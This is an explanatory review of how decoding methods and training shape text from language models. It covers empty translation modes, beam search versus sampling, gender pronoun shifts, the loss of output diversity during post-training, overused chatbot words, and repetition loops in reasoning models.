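When exact search returns an empty translation, search error can't be the cause, but the model or the objective still could be. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, while Shi and colleagues traced the problem to two design choices.

One explanation for empty translations is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. These reductions compound over a long sentence. Without smoothing, the share of empty translations from German to English fell from 52.5% to 43%.

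The other is the use of the same end marker for sentences of every length. The model learns that this token is common, so it gives the token some probability even in the first position, where it never occurred in training. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share dropped from 52.5% to 2.5%. Since the training data contained no empty translations, this is strong evidence of a model error. But the output was still a quarter too short, so the new markers removed only part of the preference for brevity. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) provides similar evidence, reporting that models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero were much less likely to rate the empty translation above the beam search output.

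Yan and colleagues cut the rate of empty modes from 64.7% to 0.9% by adding machine-generated translations to the training data. But in their tests, standard Transformers ranked their most probable translations no better than chance, and even the model with the 0.9% rate still had considerable errors. A low rate of empty modes is therefore poor evidence that a model ranks translations well.

When a sentence has many good translations, the model has to divide probability among them. In *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, Borgeaud and Emerson (2019) compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote and an unpopular one wins.

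In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar, a task with fewer acceptable answers. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply. Even at width 500, beam search failed to find the mode, the model's most probable output, for more than 20% of sentences. In grammar correction, quality leveled off without falling, and beams wider than 10 made no search errors. The most probable correction had an average probability of 40%. The two tasks also differ in other ways, since a corrected sentence is mostly a copy of the input. Within translation, the correlation between a sentence's ambiguity and greedy search errors was only 0.24.

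Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, changed how the model represents ambiguity. In a standard model, the next-token probabilities add up to 1, so two equally good words can get at most 0.5 each. Their method, SCONES, instead estimates for each token separately whether a valid translation could continue that way, and both words can score close to 1. The training loss for each position is

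−log q(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − q(other token))

where q is the estimate and the sum runs over the rest of the vocabulary. A small α reduces the punishment for words that happen not to be in the one human translation available.

With α = 0.2, exact search from German to English scored 39.1 BLEU and beam search scored 39.3. With the standard model, they scored 23.7 and 39.6. Changing only the model thus shrank the gap between the two searches from 15.9 points to 0.2, so the gap depends on both the model and the search. With α near 1, exact search did about as badly as with the standard model, so separate estimates are not enough without the lighter penalty of a low α.

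Stahlberg and Kumar also varied ambiguity directly by training on artificial translations with different amounts of randomness. As randomness rose, exact search got much worse with the standard model but only somewhat worse with α = 0.2. This controlled test supports the ambiguity account better than the comparison between tasks does.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that noisy training data can give even a perfect model a terrible mode. Suppose a paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. Each bad text is more probable than any good abstract once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If there were only 20 good outputs, as there might be for a short sentence, ε would have to exceed one third.

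Sampling from the same model would be safe, because the bad texts would almost never appear. Other kinds of noise harm samples but not the most probable output. If one word in ten is misspelled at random, a sampled 100-word story contains ten errors on average, while the most probable story contains none.

In the translation model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the empty translation became less probable as the source grew longer, but much more slowly than any single full translation did. They then searched for the most probable translation of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation was about five times as probable as the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all the translations found this way were fluent and relevant if the length allowed a full sentence, although the computation required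 limited the search to 12 tokens.

The clean data of Shi and colleagues counts against at least the simplest form of this account. But they also found that removing sentence pairs with unusual lengths reduced empty translations from 42.5% to 1%. They attribute this to more predictable lengths, but the same filter would also remove translations cut short by mistake, so the result fits both explanations.

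Eikema and Aziz object to judging a model by its mode, the single most probable translation, at all. When they drew 1,000 translations per sentence, the empty translation came up at least once for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair and test set. For those sentences, it came up 1.2 times on average. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and vocabulary, while beam search output was usually shorter. On this view, the problem is the objective of finding the most probable translation, which holds so little of the total probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

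One proposed method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples a set of translations and returns the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation is unlikely to be chosen because it resembles none of the others. Across six language directions, this method averaged 28.8 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human translations, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It did better where training data were scarce and worse between English and German.

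"Arbitrary" is too strong, however, because probability does carry some information about quality. The most probable translation of a fixed length is reliably fluent, and exact search at the length of the human translation beats beam search. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge the whole distribution, but it looks for the causes of bad modes and for ways to use probability despite them.

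The four accounts are largely compatible. Ambiguity lowers the probability of each good translation, while noise and smoothing keep the probability of the empty translation from becoming negligible. The dispute is mostly about whether the remedy should be a different model, a search restricted to sensible outputs, or a different objective.

### Do large language models still have bad modes?

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other groups had trained to follow instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Among the non-empty modes, LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a piece of it, and 46 of Alpaca's were a placeholder for "no output". Questions with a single factual answer usually had sensible modes, while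 most of the empty modes came from open-ended requests. Instruction training helped, but these models are small by 2026 standards.

Newer work mostly repeats earlier findings. Aboulalaâ describes the most probable long text as systematically atypical, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2019 as evidence that quality falls beyond a certain beam width.

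No exact searches of the largest current models seem to have been published, so whether their modes are still degenerate is an open question. If the noise argument is right, the modes would be degenerate for long, open-ended answers, even in a model that fits its data perfectly. Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers would counteract this. Users would rarely notice degenerate modes, because chat systems generally sample their answers.

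## One model decoded in several ways: word choice, pronouns and variety

Exact search can show whether a system found the most probable text, but most systems that write text today don't search for it. To learn what decoding itself contributes, researchers can decode one trained model with two methods and compare both results with human writing. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) did this with beam search and sampling in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*.

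### Pronouns at equal quality

On a fully trained model, beam search scored 14 BLEU points higher than sampling. A gap that large makes the outputs hard to compare, because good translations differ from bad ones in many ways. Roberts and colleagues therefore equalized the scores in one German-to-English test. They compared samples from the fully trained model with beam search outputs from a model trained for only a third of one pass through the training data.

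| | Sampling, fully trained model | Beam search, a third of an epoch |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Recall of "she" | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Recall of "her" | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Beam search had higher recall than sampling for male pronouns, meaning that it reproduced a larger share of the male pronouns the human translators used. It also replaced "she" and "her" with male pronouns more often, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones. It was less accurate on rare words and scored lower on short sentences.

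Equalizing the scores meant changing both the model and the search. After a third of an epoch, a network has had little chance to learn rare words or the German cues that call for "she", so it may favor common words under any decoding method. The drop from 0.35 to 0.04 therefore combines the effects of beam search and short training. Samples from the undertrained model would have helped separate the two.

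The paper's other results come from fully trained models and do not have this problem. Roberts and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and the beam width up to 10, mainly for English-to-German translation.

- **Word frequencies:** Samples at temperature 1 matched human translations about as closely as two sets of human translations matched each other. Beam search output was further away.
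- **Punctuation:** It became rarer as the temperature fell, and widening the beam did little to restore it.
- **Copying:** Beam search returned too many sentences that shared more than half their words with the source. At temperature 1, the rate was nearly the same as in the training data.
- **Pronouns:** Lower temperatures and beam search both raised the share of the German "sie", which is common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". From German or French into English, where male pronouns are more common, the shift favored male pronouns.

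The reversal between languages suggests that search favors whichever pronoun is more frequent. But these figures are shares of all pronouns, not error rates, so they don't show how much of the gap in recall would remain with a fully trained model.

The evidence suggests that decoding affects punctuation, copying and word frequencies, since a single model came close to human rates under sampling and departed from them under search. Pruning is probably not the main cause, because low temperatures also reduced punctuation and shifted the pronouns without any pruning. Low temperatures and beam search both increase the preference for probable tokens.

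### From a modest majority to near-unanimity

Suppose a source sentence doesn't specify a person's gender, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so human translators write "he" in 70% of such cases.

| Decoding | Share of "she" | Pronoun matches the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 58% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 20% | 62% |
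| Temperature 0.2 | 1.4% | 69% |
| Greedy | 0% | 70% |

When a model gives "he" a 70% probability and "she" 30%, greedy decoding chooses "he" every time. This also matches the human translation most often, because "he" is the best guess for any single sentence. A score that averages over sentences, as BLEU does, will therefore favor the procedure that removes "she" altogether. The effect occurs only when the pronoun is uncertain. If the source makes "she" 98% probable, every procedure nearly always returns it.

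Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) found in *First the Worst* that better search would not fix this. They tested three translation models, without changing them, on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of someone identified by profession, and counted how often the translation had the right gender.

| Search and final choice | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
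| Width 4, most probable | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Width 20, most probable | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Width 20, best gender agreement | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Same, after a second search through gendered variants | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |

A wider beam made the most probable translation slightly less accurate, so few of these mistakes can be search errors in the strict sense. The correct version was often among the 20 candidates but had a lower probability. Accuracy rose when Saunders and colleagues changed the objective, ranking the candidates first by agreement with the English pronoun and only then by probability. The results in the lower two rows rely on labels that identify the person and the gender, but a language model that inferred them did almost as well (81.8% for German in the last row). BLEU on ordinary test sets barely changed.

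In one of their examples, "who" in an English news sentence refers to a politician named Calderon, and only earlier sentences show that the German pronoun should be feminine. The model gave the masculine version a log-probability of −12.3 and the feminine one −14.6, or odds of about ten to one in favor of the masculine. If these were the only two candidates, sampling would return the feminine version about 9% of the time, and beam search never would. For pronouns, the imbalance comes from the model and its training data, and choosing the most probable translation makes it nearly total.

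### Temperature against training in chatbots

Chatbots generally sample, so beam search cannot explain why their answers are so alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this similarity in *Verbalized Sampling* with five requests for a joke about coffee, all of which produced the same joke about a mugging. A low temperature could cause this through the mechanism just described, as could training that concentrates the model's probabilities on a few answers.

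*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the two using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other, and reinforcement learning is the last stage.

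The Think and Instruct lines of models went through the same training stages with different data. Think's examples came from two other AI models, and Instruct's came from a broader mix. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

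| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced variety by only 11%. This comparison understates how much temperature can reduce variety, because the truncation changed too. Nucleus sampling kept the top 70% of probability at temperature 1.0 and the top 95% at 0.6, and the looser cutoff would have offset part of the loss. A temperature of 0 would have removed all variety from any of the models. The figures support only the narrower claim that training reduced variety much more than a switch between two ordinary settings.

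Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety because most of the added randomness produces errors. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a chatbot opens a story with a lighthouse. A temperature of 2 cuts those odds to about 10 to 1, but it does the same to every other 99-to-1 choice, including the second half of a word or the verb that grammar requires.

The Think models' creative writing became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories also got much better, with an AI judge preferring them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

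Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test.

They also stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering. On one set of news articles, this raised the variety of summaries from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. That contradicts their conclusion that the change restored no variety. The share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary also fell from 98% to 50%. The extra variety may therefore come mostly from bad summaries, but the way the model generates its answer clearly had some effect.

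The prompt can have a larger effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked chatbots for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. The scores below, averaged over several models, measure variety of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
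| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, which lets the model consider its earlier items and avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers. Both requests increase variety without changing the model's weights, so training had not erased the other jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This is hard to reconcile with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem, though the two papers tested different models and tasks.

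### What the reward does to variety

Preference training and reinforcement learning often use the penalized objective from the discussion of best-of-N, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In its ideal result, the odds between two answers a and b, with original probabilities p and rewards r, are

p(a)/p(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this. When the penalty is weak, tiny differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, giving one answer a reward 0.01 higher than another multiplies its odds against the other by about 22,000. When two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change. If the original model favored one of two equally rewarded correct solutions nine to one, the ideal result does too, whatever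 the value of β.

Both consequences hold for any training algorithm that reaches the optimum, so this is an effect of the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose changing the reward. To make two good answers equally probable, the rarer one needs a bonus of β times the logarithm of the original odds between them, which is 0.22 for odds of nine to one and β = 0.1. The researchers report that a method based on this idea increased variety without reducing quality.

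Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute the loss of variety to the form of KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes, which leads a model to concentrate on some good regions and neglect others. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the opposite form can also produce a concentrated optimum under common settings. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a weak penalty favors whatever raises the share of valid answers, even if that reduces variety.

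The argument about the optimum is incomplete when there is no penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the same reward, so the training procedure determines which mixture the model learns. On a set of school mathematics problems, this stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line. Part of that loss may be a search artifact of training. One possible cause is the clipping rule, which later experiments on random rewards examine.

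Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that the people who supply the preferences favor typical text. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the answer's log-probability under the base model. To estimate α, they compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Some of this may be a preference for real quality, since typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, which a correctness rating would not capture.

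Among answers of equal true quality, the ideal result becomes proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. *Verbalized Sampling* compares this to lowering the temperature, but this exponent sharpens the distribution over whole texts, which can have the opposite effect, as it did on B u in the small tree. Typicality bias would therefore make a chatbot return its most probable complete answer more often, which a low temperature doesn't reliably do.

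Preference data cannot be the only cause of sameness, because the Think models lost most of their variety before the preference stage. Results for other models differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match. In Olmo 3, different data changed the stage at which the two lines lost variety, but both ended with nearly the same amount, so the data alone do not explain the final level.

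Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, for the finding that aligned models give very similar outputs across many model families and sizes. Decoding is unlikely to be the cause, because a low temperature pushes each model towards its own most probable answers, and those coincide only if the models already give high probability to the same answers. Shared training data or similar preferences could explain that overlap.

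The evidence suggests that the overall sameness of outputs comes from training, through both the example answers and the reward. Ordinary decoding settings matter less, and how a user asks can matter a good deal.

### Stock words

Chatbots also overuse certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, traced this overuse by comparing two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta: the base model and Instruct, which Meta had trained further on instructions and preferences. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more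 frequent in Instruct's text than in the real second halves.

The largest increases are less certain than they look because they start from small counts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words, but in a collection of 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences. "Underscore" rose from about ten occurrences to more than 250.

Instruct differs from the base model in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward thought the other differences were unlikely to affect word choice, but the large effect of supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3 is a reason to doubt this. Because of these differences, they tested directly whether people prefer the overused words. They used Instruct to generate many versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of these words. They recruited participants from the Global South, where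 companies often hire raters. The participants chose the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

A preference that slight could still have a large effect. In the standard model of preferences, the odds that a rater picks one text over another are e raised to the difference in reward, so a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.096. Under the penalized objective, that difference multiplies the odds of the preferred text over the other by 2.6 if β is 0.1, and by about 120 if β is 0.02.

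But the evidence for the preference itself is weak. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have learned to associate the word with chatbots. Juzek and Ward's earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggests something similar for "delve".

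There is strong evidence that stock words come from training after the base stage, and weaker evidence that raters' preferences are the reason. Decoding is a secondary cause. A low temperature makes a stock word more common where it is already the most probable choice, and usually rarer where another word is more probable.

### Telling machine text from human text

Roberts and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate machine translations from human ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified beam search output with more than 60% accuracy, but it could not distinguish translations sampled at temperature 1 from human ones. A larger classifier, built on the neural language model BERT, did better, but it was also less accurate on samples than on beam search output.

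Sampling made machine output hard to detect only when the model's probabilities were close to human usage. The easiest output to detect was sampled at temperature 1 from a model trained with label smoothing, which in this case reserved 10% of the probability for incorrect tokens. If a model learned that target exactly, about one token in ten would be random, and 88% of 20-token sentences would contain at least one random token. Beam search almost never picks such tokens, so the same model's output looked normal with beam search.

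This limits what the 2020 result implies for chatbots. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces a model's word frequencies, and after preference training those frequencies no longer match those of human writing. A word-frequency classifier relies on evidence like the 813 words that Llama Instruct overused. Decoding made the text of the translation model without label smoothing detectable, but changing a chatbot's temperature would probably leave much of the evidence in place.

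## Repetition loops at low temperature

Under greedy decoding, a language model often starts repeating one phrase and never stops. The same model rarely does this when it samples at temperature 1. A chatbot's stock words, by contrast, would mostly remain if the temperature changed. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of repetition loops since 2019, although the loops look like a simple artifact of the search procedure.

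### Decoding, loss or data

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used "neural text degeneration" to mean output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages using several decoding methods, and counted how many of 5,000 continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

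| Method | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, top 95% | 0.36% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Every row except the last uses the same model, so the differences among those rows come from decoding. Wider beams looped less, but largely because their output was shorter.

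Holtzman and colleagues argued that the loops came from trying to maximize probability, not from search errors. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text would never be the most probable text even under a much better model. GPT-2 gave the tokens of its greedy text an average probability of about 67%, against 8% for the tokens of human text, so human text was not the optimum that the search missed. The loops may not be the optimum either. For one of their prompts, beam search with a width of 64 or more stopped immediately after the prompt, much like the empty translations described earlier.

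Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, kept greedy decoding and changed the training loss. They added the term

−Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum runs over tokens c that have already appeared in the text, so the model pays for expecting them again. In a further round of training, the model wrote its own continuations and paid for repeated sequences in them. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, against 0.6% in human text. Under beam search it fell from 52.3% to 1.3%. The model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

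Welleck and colleagues concluded that the standard loss was a primary cause of repetition loops. But a penalty on repetition can reduce repetition whatever caused it, so the experiment shows that training can prevent most loops but doesn't show that the standard loss creates them.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) studied how training data affects repetition. They sorted training text into six parts by how often word pairs recurred, trained a GPT-2 model on each part, and decoded greedily. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Meta's Llama 2. Repeated pairs made up 47.8% of its greedy output before fine-tuning and 15.1% after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning instead on instruction data built from Wikipedia,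 which had nearly twice as many repeated pairs, resulted in 54.1%. The two instruction sets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of repetition less well than the GPT-2 experiment.

The three results are compatible. Neither ordinary training nor greedy decoding is enough on its own to produce loops. When GPT-2 samples from its own probabilities, it loops about as rarely as people do, and a model trained against repetition seldom loops under greedy decoding.

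### Reasoning models loop again

Larger models and better instruction data made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It sampled 20 responses per problem at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred in it at least 20 times.

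| Model | Looping at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

(1.5B means 1.5 billion parameters.) Looping fell as temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. A looser criterion that counted any 10-token sequence occurring ten times would raise the figure for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases Pipis and colleagues inspected were false alarms, such as a formula the model kept using.

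The OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating the responses of a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. The smallest student looped in 30% of responses, compared with the teacher's 4%, so it must have learned something wrong. Under greedy decoding, this student looped 51% of the time on the third of problems it found hardest at temperature 0.8, compared with 13% on the easiest third.

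The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

### An easy step beside a hard one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors turn into loops, one of which they call risk aversion. Suppose at some point in a solution the teacher writes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The restatement is easy to imitate, but the correct step depends on details the student can't distinguish, so it rates five different steps as equally likely.

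Let q₀ be the student's probability for restating and q₁ to q₅ its probabilities for the five steps. Averaged over many such situations, its training loss is

−0.3 log q₀ − 0.7 × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅) / 5

which is lowest at q₀ = 0.3 and 0.14 for each of the others. Given what the student can tell apart, these are the best possible probabilities, and they still put 70% on moving forward. But greedy decoding compares single options, and 0.3 beats 0.14. The student restates the fact, arrives at the same point with the same probabilities, and restates it again. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough for this, since each would get only 0.23.

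Applying the temperature formula to both sets of probabilities shows how differently the two models respond.

| Temperature | Student restates | Student takes the correct step | Teacher takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Lowering the temperature improves the teacher model's performance but leaves the student model stuck in repetition loops. Raising it gets the student out of these loops, but four out of five of its moves are still wrong.

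One of the looping responses fits this pattern. The problem was about sorting pairs of letters into words, and the 1.5B student kept repeating that each word is its two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 graded the continuations and found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and only one of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8.

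Nobody can list all the possible next steps in real mathematics, so Pipis and colleagues also built a task where all of them can be listed. A start point connects to a junction, and from there five roads lead to five dead ends, one of which is the goal. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links, the start and the goal, and has to write out a walk. Along a road there is only one way forward, but to choose the right road at the junction, the model would have to trace it back from the goal through the list. Earlier work found that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this. The training walks step forward with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3, as in the worked example.

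Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer on two million such walks. When the roads were four links long, its walks under greedy decoding went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, although picking a road at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the roads were two links long, the model learned which road to take at the junction, and the loops almost disappeared. The decoding and the jumps back were the same in both cases, so the loops came from the difficulty of choosing the right road.

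In a variant with long roads, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong road first. The model's accuracy on this variant rose from near zero under greedy decoding to 72.25% at temperature 1, but its walks still averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

### The same mistake at every return

A model can also loop when nothing is hard to learn. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student repeatedly made the same algebra mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues attribute such cases to errors that are correlated over time, meaning that a model tends to favor the same option whenever it returns to a similar decision.

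To isolate this, they changed the training walks so that each one picks a road at random and returns to the start only from a wrong dead end. The ideal probability for each road at the junction is 0.2, and the trained model's probabilities were slightly off. Its top choice was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time, and its second choice was the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model was doing more than copying its own earlier moves. Under greedy decoding, it took its favourite road almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At every positive temperature tested, accuracy was about 99%. At temperature 1, the walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 steps against 29.9).

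These loops come almost entirely from the search procedure, though Pipis and colleagues count them, too, as an error in learning. A perfect learner would give each of the five roads a probability of exactly 0.2, and greedy decoding would have to break the tie. With a fixed rule for ties, it would take the same road every time. The task requires variety, and greedy decoding provides none unless the probabilities change between visits.

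Variety in the training data can prevent loops even without random sampling. When each road in the training walks became 0.1 less likely after its first visit, greedy decoding never repeated a road and always reached the goal.

Hard choices and persistent errors can also combine to cause loops. In another version there are ten roads, and the training walks take the correct one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A student that cannot tell the roads apart tries one and fails. It can now recognize that road as a wrong one that the walk has used, so it assigns that road a probability of 12.5%. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or 9.7% each. The road that just failed is now the most probable, so greedy decoding takes it again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their finding of 15% accuracy under greedy decoding and 80% at temperature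 1.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Loops tend to strengthen once they start. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, even if the phrase was random. In the looping responses that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 as the loop went on. They reproduced this in the task with long roads by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop. That was too few to change how the model began a walk, but after several rounds of a loop, the model gave continuing it a probability close to 1.

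Repetitive text already in the context can also keep a better model looping. When QwQ-32B continued its student model's output from the middle of one loop, all five of its greedy continuations stayed in the loop.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats a loop as a trap that randomness can break. Let Δ be the gap in log-probability between the repeating token and its best rival. At temperature T, the odds of drawing the rival are e^(−Δ/T). Over N tokens that makes about N × e^(−Δ/T) chances to escape, which reaches one when

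T = Δ / ln N

With a gap of 5, the temperature needed to leave a loop is 0.72 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.49 for one of 30,000. Farid found this dependence on length in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. Larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop, so greater size may make loops rarer but harder to escape.

Farid also tried raising the temperature only when a loop began, and rolling the text back to where the loop started. Both methods removed exact loops, but neither produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

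### What temperature repairs

By the definitions used here, loops are a search artifact, because raising the temperature reduces them without any change to the model. They are also a model effect, because under the same greedy decoding a 1.5B model loops twice as often as a 32B one. The junction task shows that decoding interacts with what the model failed to learn, since temperature makes almost no difference to looping when roads are short but a large difference when they are long.

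Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. The extra length fits the idea of wasted steps, but it is weaker evidence than the junction task, since training can lengthen responses for other reasons and a small model may need more attempts. The evidence that risk aversion operates in real models comes from a few responses studied in detail. There is much better support for the broader claim that learning errors of some kind matter.

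Compressing a model provides another test because it adds errors without retraining. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) stored the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at two bits each. For the 32B model, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 cut loops from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. Temperature made no difference for the 8B model, which had an accuracy of 16% to 17% and looped or was cut off in almost all its responses. Randomness seems to help when the errors are moderate but not when they are severe.

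Greedy decoding can reduce accuracy even without compression. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 300 competition problems. The model solved 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. With greedy decoding, 92% of its failures hit the length limit. More than half of those would have been correct if the model had been made to answer at some earlier point, so it often failed because it did not stop in time.

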